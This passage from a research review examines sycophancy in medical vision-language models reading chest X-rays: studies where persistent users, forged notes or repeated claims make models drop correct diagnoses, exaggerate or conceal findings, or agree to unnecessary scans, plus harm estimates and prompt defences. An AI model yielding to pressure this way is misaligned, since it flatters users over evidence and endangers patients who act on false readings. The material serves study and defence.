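where *D*ₜ is the distance between the model's behaviour and that of a reference model at turn *t*, *g*ₜ is a systematic pull that depends on this distance, *η*ₜ is bounded noise and *δ*ₜ is the effect of any reminders. If *g*ₜ turns negative when the distance gets large, the conversation pulls itself back. In the experiments, the distance did level off instead of growing with every turn. But a level can be stable and still be wrong: a model that settles on "large effusion" and stays there has stopped drifting, which is no help to a patient whose effusion is small.

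### From text to chest X-rays

The percentages from text-only tests don't carry over to images. A follow-up suggesting the wrong answer cut MedGemma 4B's accuracy on text-only exam questions from 64.2% to 54.2% on average. When Ahmed and colleagues asked the same model about medical images, it gave up nearly every correct answer. The images may not be the cause, because the image test also had a more persistent user and allowed only one sentence of reasoning, while the exam test let the model reason step by step.

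The answer format probably matters too. After four objections, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 91.9% of its open-ended diagnoses but only 35.4% of its yes/no/maybe answers. Yes/no tests on X-rays could therefore overstate how often a model would reverse itself in a written report.

Order and wording seem likely to matter for both kinds of model. Both have changed correct answers after a single objection or a plausible document. Small steps may well work on both too, but the text-only medical studies only count changed answers and don't measure changes of degree.

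Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly study exaggeration and concealment in chest X-ray dialogue. In *MSIA*, they report an average success rate of 76.67% over several turns across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their abstract doesn't give the number of conversations, so the rate could mean 23 successes out of 30, with a margin of error running from roughly 58% to 90%, or 230 out of 300, which would narrow it to about 72% to 81%.

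The abstract also leaves out who or what judged success, whether there was a neutral conversation of the same length, and how many of the successes were exaggeration and how many were concealment.

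## Why can the conversation outweigh the image?

Flip rates count changed answers without explaining them. Researchers have several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same answer:

- Training on human approval has rewarded the model for agreeing.
- The model gives text more weight than the image.
- It treats each repetition of a claim as new evidence.
- It detects the finding, but the finding doesn't determine the answer.

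The best evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing in the model or its input and check whether the answer changes. Measurements of a model's internal states are weaker evidence, because a model can hold information that it never uses. Few of the interventions so far involve medical images, and none is limited to chest X-rays.

### Training that rewards agreement

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which makes the answers people prefer more likely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reviews earlier research in which both people and the automatic raters used in training gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user. Such ratings reward agreement even when the user is wrong. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which presents an early sycophancy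 benchmark for VLMs covering ten kinds of visual task, found that models agreed with users even when the image contradicted them.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users only to win their approval. They gave four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, text-only multiple-choice questions and told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, although a model that agreed only to win approval should agree less when the user can't see its answer.

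Models adopted the same wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when the user suggested it. When the user and a trustworthy-looking source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

These results don't rule out approval training as the origin of the behaviour, because training could have left a general habit of agreeing that no longer depends on who reads the answer. The models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Comparing versions of one model with and without approval training would test this more directly.

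Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is too much of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. To test this, they identified the 1,000 weights (out of billions) that contributed most to giving in to users in two small language models, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often, and their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources when their first answer was wrong.

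The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the weights matched those from the original search, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some, but not all, of their weights.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes another internal intervention, again on text alone. The researchers copied internal activity from a run without a misleading opinion into a run with one. This began to restore the original answer at around layer 12, although the model doesn't start retrieving its answer until layer 17. The opinion therefore seems to affect the model before it has an answer. This doesn't fit the idea that the model first reaches the correct answer and then replaces it with one that agrees with the user.

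### More weight on text than on the image

Misleading text influenced chest X-ray models much more than misleading pictures did, but that comparison doesn't show how much the models relied on the X-ray itself. One way to find out is to remove the image, as Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) did in *Position, Not Provenance*. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B on 1,000 questions per model from VQA-RAD, which includes chest X-rays and other scans.

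Each model first explained its answer. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the explanation, such as the side, the size or whether a finding was present, so that it implied a different answer. When the researchers gave each model the image again with the edited explanation as "evidence", LLaVA-Med changed 36.3% of its answers and MedGemma changed 55.9%. These figures cover only closed questions, mostly yes/no, where the edit should have changed the answer.

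With a plain grey picture in place of the scan, the rates rose to 38.7% for MedGemma and 68.3% for LLaVA-Med. The real scan had therefore kept MedGemma's rate about 12 percentage points lower and LLaVA-Med's about 2 points lower. Bhowal and Mahanta take the smaller rise as a sign that LLaVA-Med relies more on the image. The opposite seems more likely, since replacing the scan barely changed LLaVA-Med's rate.

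In this test, the researchers instructed the models to trust the evidence. Without that instruction, MedGemma's rate with the real image fell to 46.9%, while LLaVA-Med's didn't change significantly. MedGemma's accuracy also fell from 80.8% to 71.8% when the researchers gave it its own *unedited* explanation as evidence. Extra text can apparently make answers less accurate even when it doesn't contradict them.

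An apparent preference for text may partly be an effect of order. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) notes that a test that always presents the image and the text in the same order can't distinguish the two effects. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) moves the same misleading paragraph around a text-only prompt to separate the effect of its position from that of its apparent sender, and concludes that position matters more. In a dialogue about an X-ray, the image usually comes first and the user's latest objection last, so position could explain some of the objection's influence.

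A model with a fixed preference for text would have a different problem from one that reads images badly and sensibly relies on the notes. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) investigates this by making the image or the text harder to read in four steps and tracking which one the model follows. It describes the models' reliance as dependent on the task, so results from charts or street scenes may not apply to X-rays.

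### Counting one claim several times

Log-odds make it easy to see what repetition could do. If *p* is the model's confidence that an effusion is present, its log-odds are

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A value of 0 means 50% confidence, and positive values favour the effusion. Independent pieces of evidence simply add up on this scale.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts at log-odds of 0 for an effusion and the image adds 3, which gives about 95% confidence that there is one. The user then says there is no effusion, and the model subtracts 1. That would be the right weight if the user were about 2.7 times as likely to say this when there is no effusion as when there is one. The user then keeps repeating the claim without adding any new information.

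| Times the user has made the claim | Confidence if each time counts as −1 | Confidence if the claim counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 27% | 88% |

A reader who recognises the repetitions as one claim subtracts 1 once and stays near 88%. Dropping to 27% mistakenly counts one person's insistence as four opinions. That drop would be justified if four people had examined the patient independently and each of their opinions was worth −1.

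There is little direct evidence that models make this mistake. Shapira and colleagues tested claims backed by several independent sources, but they didn't test what happens when one user repeats the same claim. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the flips came before the user had repeated anything. Repetition could explain at most the remaining third, and in two of the three scripts the user also cited new people. Yes/no answers may hide some of the effect, though, because they don't show a gradual loss of confidence.

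A claim might also count more than once if it becomes part of the model's own writing. Bhowal and Mahanta placed an edited explanation where the model normally writes its reasoning, so the model continued from the text as if it had written it. LLaVA-Med then gave the answer implied by the edit 73.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% when the same text appeared as outside evidence. For MedGemma, the figures were 61.6% and 55.9%.

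Merely labeling the text as the model's own earlier finding did not have this effect. With that label, LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer only 16.0% of the time, and MedGemma 45.9%. The effect came from the text's position, at least for LLaVA-Med. So if a model writes "moderate effusion" to accommodate a user, those words might push the rest of its answer further in that direction. But the experiment covered only reasoning within a single reply, so it doesn't show how much a concession from an earlier turn would matter.

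### Detecting a finding without using it

A model might also detect the effusion and still answer that there is none. In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure using everyday photographs and no pressure from a user. They asked five models questions such as "What colour is the car?" about a photo of several cars in different colours. The right response was to list the possibilities or ask which car the user meant. On one set of photos, the models gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time.

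When the instructions told the models to list the candidates before answering, they still committed to one answer in 10% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract gives a rate above 95% for models that had listed the candidates correctly, but the results show that rate only when nobody asked for a list.)

Marking the objects in the photo raised the share of correct responses to only 18.3% on average. Combining the same marks with a procedure (inspect, judge, then decide) raised it to 89.4%. The visual information was the same in both conditions, so the marks alone can't explain the improvement. Some of it may have come from the procedure allowing the models to ask for clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and did well with either the list or the marks alone.

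*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attended to the right part of an image while giving a wrong answer. This is a correlation, but the researchers also highlighted that part of the image, and the answers improved. The test again used general images.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced ordinary photos with black images and asked nine models 1,000 questions each. They checked whether the black image made statements such as "the image is black" more probable, whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and whether the model answered the question anyway. Hong and Quan call the combination of all three visual sycophancy, and it occurred in 28.1% of cases. In another 47.8%, the model detected the black image and said so or declined to answer. An earlier version of the paper reported a visual sycophancy rate of 75.9% because it had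 counted many refusals as invented answers.

Replacing the image tests whether it affects the models' answers, but the evidence from inside the models is correlational. A simple classifier could use the models' internal states to tell, with at least 99% accuracy, whether the image was black. Hong and Quan acknowledge that this doesn't show that the models used that information or encoded the right answer to the question. Detecting a black image is also much easier than detecting a little fluid beside a lung.

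Visual sycophancy in this sense differs from giving in to a user. Qwen3-VL-8B handled black images correctly in 92.7% of cases, but it abandoned more than half of its correct medical answers in conversation with Ahmed and colleagues' scripted user.

*Talked Out of the Truth* reports the most relevant medical experiment. The researchers selected questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried. They replaced its reasoning under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, kept the image and the user's claim, and asked only for a final answer. This restored the correct answer on 79.2% of maths problems with figures but only 31.4% of questions about pathology slides, so faulty reasoning had caused most of the errors on the maths problems.

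In more than two thirds of the pathology cases, the model still answered wrongly with its own correct reasoning in context. This fits the idea that a model can have the evidence and not use it, as do the models that rejected a forged prescription and later adopted its diagnosis. But these were the hardest cases, from only three models, and the original reasoning may have contained little visual evidence. Some of the first answers may also have been lucky guesses, since the pathology questions were all yes/no.

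Bhowal and Mahanta's results may not conflict with this. Their models usually followed the reasoning they were given, but no user in their test was arguing for another answer. Written reasoning may guide a medical answer fairly well until a user contradicts it, although the two studies used different models and images.

The influence of the reasoning also varied with the detail edited. When the edited text was placed where the model's own text would go, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits about whether a finding was present but only 17.2% of edits that swapped left and right. For MedGemma, the rates were 74.3% and 47.4%. A model could therefore name the correct lung in its explanation and the wrong one in its answer. Only 9 of LLaVA-Med's usable edits and 12 of MedGemma's concerned severity, which is too few to say much about exaggeration.

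### When the answer should change

Context should often change how a doctor reads an X-ray. If a patient has a pale patch in the lung, three days of fever and cough make pneumonia a more likely explanation, while months of weight loss make a tumour more of a concern. A model that gave the same answer in both cases would not be using relevant evidence, so a change in its answer based on the patient's history is not in itself a fault.

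A model that resists users' suggestions can also reject good advice. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better on the user's suggestions alone, but neither model distinguished very sharply between the user and the better source.

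Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by how well it was supported at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. So a model that follows a credible but false preliminary note may have updated reasonably, while one that drops a wrong reading only because the user insisted has yielded, even though its answer improved. Flip rates and switch-to-wrong rates can't show this difference because they are calculated by comparing answers with the truth, regardless of how good the reasons for changing were.

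Researchers can separate updating from yielding by keeping the claim the same and varying the support for it. The model's answer should change more when the source is more reliable, and it should stop changing when the user only repeats the claim. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. This shows that the models were sensitive to evidence, but they could still be giving every source too much weight.

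It also matters which part of the answer changes. For the patient with a small effusion from earlier, the difference might look like this:

| What the model learns | Justified updating | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| She has developed a fever | Infection is more likely and she needs a quicker review, but the effusion is still small | The effusion is now large |
| She feels sure it is serious | Little or no change, and a question about her symptoms | A pneumonia appears in the answer |
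| She says so three more times | No further change | The answer grows more alarming each time |
| A radiologist's report on the same X-ray calls the effusion moderate | "Moderate" becomes more likely, and the answer cites the report | The answer presents "moderate" as the model's own reading of the image |

The last case is easier to check if the model lists its findings from the image separately from the claims in the text. One of the prompts in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) requires this. Even then, a model could copy the report's claim into its list of visual evidence.

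A model also can't always know how much support a claim has. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a model that sees only the text can't tell whether it came from a genuine source or a user if either could have produced it. Anyone who can type a convincing radiologist's report can therefore influence the model as much as a radiologist can. Even a model that weighed evidence perfectly could be misled this way, unless something outside the conversation verified where the report came from.

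## What harm could a manipulated reading do?

A wrong answer from a model harms a patient only if someone acts on it. For a single reading, the probability of harm is the product of four others:

P(harm) = P(push) × P(change) × P(action) × P(injury).

The chance that a patient is harmed is the product of four probabilities: that something in the conversation or the file pushes the model toward a wrong answer, that the push changes the answer, that someone acts on the changed answer, and that the action (or the failure to act) hurts the patient. Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. Flip rates and switch-to-wrong rates measure only the second, usually with a user or a note that is always wrong. Suppose 1 reading in 100 contains such a push, half of the pushes change the answer, a doctor follows a third of the changed answers, and a tenth of those decisions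 injure the patient. About 1 patient in 6,000 would then be harmed, even though the push works 50% of the time in the laboratory.

### From the answer to the patient

In a radiology department, a radiologist is usually the first to read a model's text. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) describes a trial in which junior radiologists edited drafts written by a model called Janus-Pro-CXR, and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised every report. A false finding or an omission would have had to get past both radiologists.

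These checks can be quick. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, cites a study in which radiologists spent 19.8 seconds on each chest X-ray with an AI draft and 34.2 seconds without one. They also detected several findings more often with the drafts, so the speed didn't make them worse overall (the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer). But 20 seconds isn't long to notice that an effusion the draft calls "moderate" is really small.

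Radiologists may also come to trust the drafts more over time. Five radiologists testing the report-writing model KARA-CXR accepted more of its drafts without changes as the study went on, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. That is reasonable if the drafts are good, but it makes a bad draft more likely to go uncorrected.

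Another check can come after the radiologist has signed the report. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that compares the finished report with the image. It identified confirmed missed findings in 0.1% of 25,104 X-rays, or about 25 patients. Because the software looks for findings that the report leaves out, it could catch a concealed finding but would do little about an invented one.

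An emergency doctor who consults the model before the radiologist's report arrives can still examine the patient and repeat the X-ray, but a patient using the model at home can't. If the model's reading wrongly includes a collapsed lung, she will probably go to a hospital, where someone can discover the mistake. She may stay at home if the reading is wrongly normal, and then nobody will check it. False reassurance is therefore harder to catch than a false alarm, even when the model is equally easy to push toward either error.

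A check can also fail when the person checking caused the error. *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* (2025), a study of children's chest X-rays, warns that users may keep prompting a model until its answer fits the diagnosis they already had in mind. In the small trial by Myronenko and colleagues, radiologists reported more confidence in their conclusions even when the model only confirmed them. A doctor who prompts a model until it confirms a wrong diagnosis could become more certain of that diagnosis than if she had not used the model.

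### Collapsed lungs and lung nodules

When a model misses a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or wrongly calls it improved, as in the VSF-Med example, the main danger is delayed treatment. A small pneumothorax often heals without drainage, but a larger one can make breathing difficult. In a tension pneumothorax, the trapped air can stop the heart from filling properly, and the patient may need drainage within minutes.

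An invented pneumothorax is usually less dangerous, because doctors can often confirm the finding with another X-ray or an ultrasound before they treat it. But if the patient is already struggling to breathe, doctors may not wait. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares AI and radiologist findings on chest X-rays, names an unnecessary chest tube as the worst likely result. Inserting one is painful and can cause bleeding or infection.

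With a lung nodule (a small round spot that may be cancer), the harm takes longer to appear. If a model leaves the nodule out of its reading, a cancer may keep growing until the patient has symptoms or another X-ray. Radiologists already miss some nodules. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* cites a 1999 study in which 19% of lung cancers visible as nodules on chest X-rays had gone unreported. A falsely reassuring reading would therefore often match a mistake that radiologists tend to make anyway.

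An invented nodule typically leads to a CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation and probably some anxious days of waiting. It is unlikely to lead to a biopsy, because the CT scan would show nothing to sample. A biopsy is more likely when the nodule is real but harmless and the model describes it as suspicious. A needle biopsy can puncture the lung and cause a pneumothorax, so exaggerating the severity of a nodule may do more harm than inventing one.

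### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, the model reads all 1,000 correctly at first, and manipulation succeeds 30% of the time in either direction. The model would miss 20 × 0.3 = 6 cases if every conversation pushed it to deny a pneumothorax, and raise 980 × 0.3 = 294 false alarms if every conversation pushed it to report one.

Comparing the two requires a judgement about how much worse a miss is. If one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, concealment scores 6 × 50 = 300 and exaggeration scores 294, which is almost a tie. The result changes a lot with the weight and with the share of patients who have the finding:

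| Share with a pneumothorax | Misses | False alarms | Misses weighted ×10 | Misses weighted ×50 | Misses weighted ×200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 298.5 | 15 | 75 | 300 |
| 2% | 6 | 294 | 60 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 30 | 270 | 300 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

In general, if a share π of patients have the finding, and concealment and exaggeration succeed at rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, the two do equal harm when the weight is

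*w* = (*s*₂ / *s*₁) × (1 − π) / π.

With equal success rates, this gives 199 when 0.5% of patients have a pneumothorax, 49 at 2% and 9 at 10%. Exaggeration might therefore be the greater concern when screening healthy people, and concealment the greater concern in intensive care, where a pneumothorax is more common and more dangerous.

An experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays) shows why success rates alone can mislead. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered images, without any dialogue, to remove or insert signs of cancer. Removing them fooled the diagnostic software in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), and inserting them did so in 209 of 319 (65.5%). Removing signs succeeded more often, but inserting them caused five times as many errors. If 5 of every 1,000 images showed cancer and all were altered, the same success rates would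 produce about 136 false alarms for every missed cancer.

These totals apply when the same fault affects every patient, such as when software attaches outdated reports to every file. When someone targets a single patient, the expected harm depends on that patient's condition. If the patient has a pneumothorax, trying to conceal it has an expected harm of 0.3 × 50 = 15, however rare the condition is in other people. If the patient is healthy, an attempt at exaggeration has an expected harm of 0.3.

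The weight also combines outcomes of different severity. Most false alarms might lead to a repeat X-ray, while a few lead to a chest tube. A hospital that confirms every pneumothorax before treating it can justify a higher weight for misses, because its false alarms do less harm. The number of false alarms still matters, since staff who see them often may start to ignore real ones.

### Do wrong AI answers mislead doctors?

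The example counts wrong answers from the model, but a doctor may reject them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists reading chest X-rays are swayed by wrong AI results. The radiologists read the same 90 images in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan for a possible lung lesion. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong.

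When the radiologists saw a false AI result of "normal" for four patients with lung cancer, they failed to recommend a scan in 20.7% to 33.0% of cases, compared with 2.7% without AI. They also recommended unnecessary scans more often when the AI result was falsely "abnormal" for eight patients without cancer, in 80.5% to 86.0% of cases rather than 51.4%. The lower rates with AI came from sessions in which the radiologists believed the AI result would be deleted from the patient's file, or in which the program drew a box around suspicious areas.

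Wrong AI results therefore misled radiologists in both directions, by similar amounts in percentage points. But the analysis covers only five radiologists, and each saw four false "normal" results per session. The high rate of unnecessary scans without AI also suggests that the eight cancer-free images already looked suspicious.

As a rough illustration, suppose radiologists like these checked the 1,000 X-rays from the pneumothorax example. Using the largest increases, about 30 percentage points for wrong reassurances and 35 for false alarms, the 6 wrong reassurances would lead to 1.8 extra misses and the 294 false alarms to about 102 wrong decisions. If each miss counts 50 times as much as a wrong decision from a false alarm, the scores would be 91 for the misses and 102 for the false alarms. Human review would prevent about two thirds of the harm and leave the two scores nearly equal.

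Newer research on mammograms suggests that false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median radiologist's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists handled false-positive prompts well. They can inspect a marked spot and reject it, but a clean result may lead them to stop searching.

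Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI gave correct suggestions for the first 10 mammograms, to earn the radiologists' trust, and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

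#### When the model explains itself

Those programs gave only a short result, while a chat model can also generate arguments for its answer. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice on chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation. Written explanations made them rely too much on the advice. Adding a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the model, reduced this overreliance.

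The quality of a model's rationale also seems to affect whether readers accept its mistakes. In a study by Song and colleagues, ten readers assessed 100 chest cases, including X-rays and CT scans, with suggestions from GPT-4o or GPT-5. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71, which would turn a 50% chance into about 63%. Greater reader expertise multiplied those odds by 0.54, which would turn 50% into 35%. In one case, one of the models mistook one kind of chest tumour for another but gave a good rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

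Longer explanations don't always make a wrong answer more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The 20 cases used CT and MRI scans. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same answer as the model in 30.6% of cases with a brief output, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 80.0% with a ranked list of five diagnoses. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning had the best overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above those working alone.

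The 80.0% figure calls for some caution because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the radiologists weren't rejecting the same wrong diagnoses. A match also doesn't prove that the model persuaded the radiologist, who might have made the same mistake alone.

Citations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 2 of 25 where none did.

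The researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so those questions may have been harder. The result is still a concern for chest X-ray dialogue, because a model misled by a false preliminary note could cite that note as its source. The doctor would see that the model had cited the note accurately and might not check whether the note itself was correct.

Some evidence on draft reports is more reassuring. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three readers simulated AI drafts for chest CT scans, with one to three errors planted in half of the drafts. The final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 59 reports, the study could also have missed a real increase in errors. Several of the researchers work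 for a radiology AI company. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which would have made an invented finding easier to notice than an omitted one.

None of these experiments showed doctors a conversation in which the model had changed its answer. A doctor who saw the whole exchange might become suspicious when "small effusion" turned into "no effusion" after the user complained. If she received only the final answer, she would not know that it had changed.

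### Talking a model into an unnecessary scan

A manipulated model could also harm a patient without misreading an image, by recommending an unnecessary test. The 38.8% figure given earlier for how often models agreed to unnecessary imaging also appears in Promptfoo's *Clinical LLM Sycophancy*, a catalogue entry from a company that sells AI testing tools. The entry links to *SycoEval-EM*, whose current version gives 44.0%, or 209 of 475 conversations. No whole number of conversations out of 475 gives 38.8%, so the lower figure probably comes from an earlier version with a different set of conversations.

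In the test, a language model played a 30-year-old with a two-day migraine who kept demanding a head CT scan for ten exchanges. Each of 19 models played the doctor, with instructions to follow guidelines that advise against a scan in such cases. Three AI judges decided whether the "doctor" had agreed to order one, and their verdicts closely matched those of two physicians on a sample of 95 conversations from all the scenarios. The test did not involve chest X-rays or real patients.

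The rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never agreed to a scan, while Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to a CT scan 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to the harms of imaging because those harms are delayed and less vivid than an overdose. If so, models that discuss chest X-rays might also agree too readily to follow-up scans, although the experiment didn't test this.

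### Clinical use and recorded incidents

Generative AI has already drafted chest X-ray reports in live care. A hospital system at Northwestern University used a model to draft reports for all plain X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) found that radiologists worked 15.5% more efficiently over 11,980 readings with the model, with no change in clinical accuracy.

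The model also screened 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed attention. Huang and colleagues report that it detected 72.7% of them and correctly cleared 99.9% of the other images, which implies roughly 100 false alarms. If misleading context caused a similar system to raise a false alarm on 1% of the images it should clear, there would be nearly 1,000. But the Northwestern system produced drafts and alerts instead of holding a conversation, so the results don't show how it would respond to an insistent user.

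Conversational models for chest X-rays appear to be at an earlier stage. Neither Google nor NVIDIA offers its model for diagnosing patients directly, and none of the studies above identifies a conversational chest X-ray tool that a regulator has authorised. Such a tool may still exist, and regulators' device lists would be the place to check.

Patients can already show X-rays to general-purpose chatbots without waiting for an authorised product. *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* tested four such models on children's X-rays and found that they recognised only 18% of the normal ones as normal. Newer models may do better, but models like these could give a healthy child's parents a false alarm even if the parents put no pressure on the chatbot.

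There is also no legal framework for deciding who is responsible when AI misses a finding, according to a researcher quoted in an article from the Radiological Society of North America. She found that radiologists' acceptance of reports from generative chest X-ray models ranged from 28% to 67%, depending on the model.

None of the studies above documents a patient harmed because conversation led a chest X-ray model to a wrong answer. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most of the studies tested either models on stored images or doctors in controlled experiments. Regulators' incident databases and hospitals' safety records would be better places to look, but they could also miss such cases, because a hospital that discovers a missed pneumothorax may record it as an ordinary reading error, especially if nobody kept the conversation that led to it.

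## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A developer can tell the model to ignore pressure, let several models vote or debate, screen the user's messages, compare the answer with one given without the conversation, or retrain the model. There is some evidence for each, but the studies that tried these defences on chest X-rays had no user arguing with the model, and those that applied pressure don't report chest X-ray results separately.

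The closest thing to an exception is Lee and colleagues' repeat test on GPT-5.5, where an instruction to prefer the image made false notes less effective. But an added instruction can also make a model give in more often, as happened with one model under some scripts when Ahmed and colleagues put a sentence about synthetic documents in the system message.

### Filtering out the pressure

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* proposes a prompt called VIPER that makes the model answer in two stages within one reply. In the first stage, the model summarises the image features, measurements and medical facts, and leaves out criticism, emotional appeals and claims about what other doctors think. In the second, it takes the role of a medical expert and must cite evidence from the image before choosing an answer. The user's message stays in the conversation,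 but the researchers expect the newer summary to influence the answer more.

The test of VIPER used 4,995 multiple-choice questions, 55% of them about pathology slides and most of the rest about scans and X-rays. It included only questions that a model had answered correctly and then got wrong under pressure, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Some wrong options are also odd. One question asks how many infarcts (areas of dead tissue) an image shows, and its four options include "hematologic" and "yes".

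The pressure took seven forms:

- a critical expert
- a senior consultant
- other doctors who agree on a different answer
- an anxious family
- warnings about the consequences of a mistake
- doubts about the image quality
- a nudge toward one particular wrong option, which the paper calls mimicry

Only the anxious family, who hope for a milder diagnosis, push in a clear direction. Their pressure changed 57.7% of the AI's correct answers on average, but many questions have no milder option, so this figure doesn't measure how often the AI hid a finding.

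Across all seven forms, the 16 models changed 55.2% of their correct answers. The average was 43.6% for commercial models, 53.3% for general open models and 70.5% for medical models. The researchers then measured "resistance", the share of these changed answers that a defence recovers. They compared VIPER with three simpler prompts, including role-playing, which tells the model to act as a confident expert.

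| Model | Correct answers lost under pressure | Recovered by role-playing | Recovered by VIPER | Still lost with VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.6% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.8% | 19.3% | 24.9% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 60.0% | 39.1% | 34% |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.8% | 25.9% | 44.2% | 38% |
| MedDR | 75.1% | 57.8% | 34.7% | 49% |

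The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the first percentage by the share that VIPER failed to recover. It assumes that VIPER never spoils an answer that the pressure hadn't changed, but the paper doesn't report whether this is true.

VIPER recovered 40.6% of lost answers on average, compared with about 36% for role-playing and about 25% each for telling the model to focus on the image or to think step by step. Guessing among four options would also recover 25%, so those last two prompts may not have helped.

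VIPER's lead over role-playing is doubtful too. Its best result, 94.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, conflicts with the paper's breakdown by type of pressure, where the same model averages 18.8%. If the lower figure is right, VIPER's overall average falls to about 36%, the same as role-playing. All the rates in the breakdown average only 33%. The breakdown also seems to be based on few cases, because GPT-4o's seven rates are all multiples of 1/35 and MedGemma's are all multiples of 1/32.

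VIPER filtered out some kinds of pressure much better than others. It recovered 55.0% of the answers lost to warnings about consequences, but only 20.3% of those lost to a critical expert and 17.7% of those lost to mimicry. With MedGemma, it recovered 96.9% for warnings and none for mimicry. VIPER may also work poorly against misleading notes, which, like mimicry, point to a particular wrong answer. A false preliminary note contains no emotional appeal to remove, and the first stage might well keep it as a medical fact.

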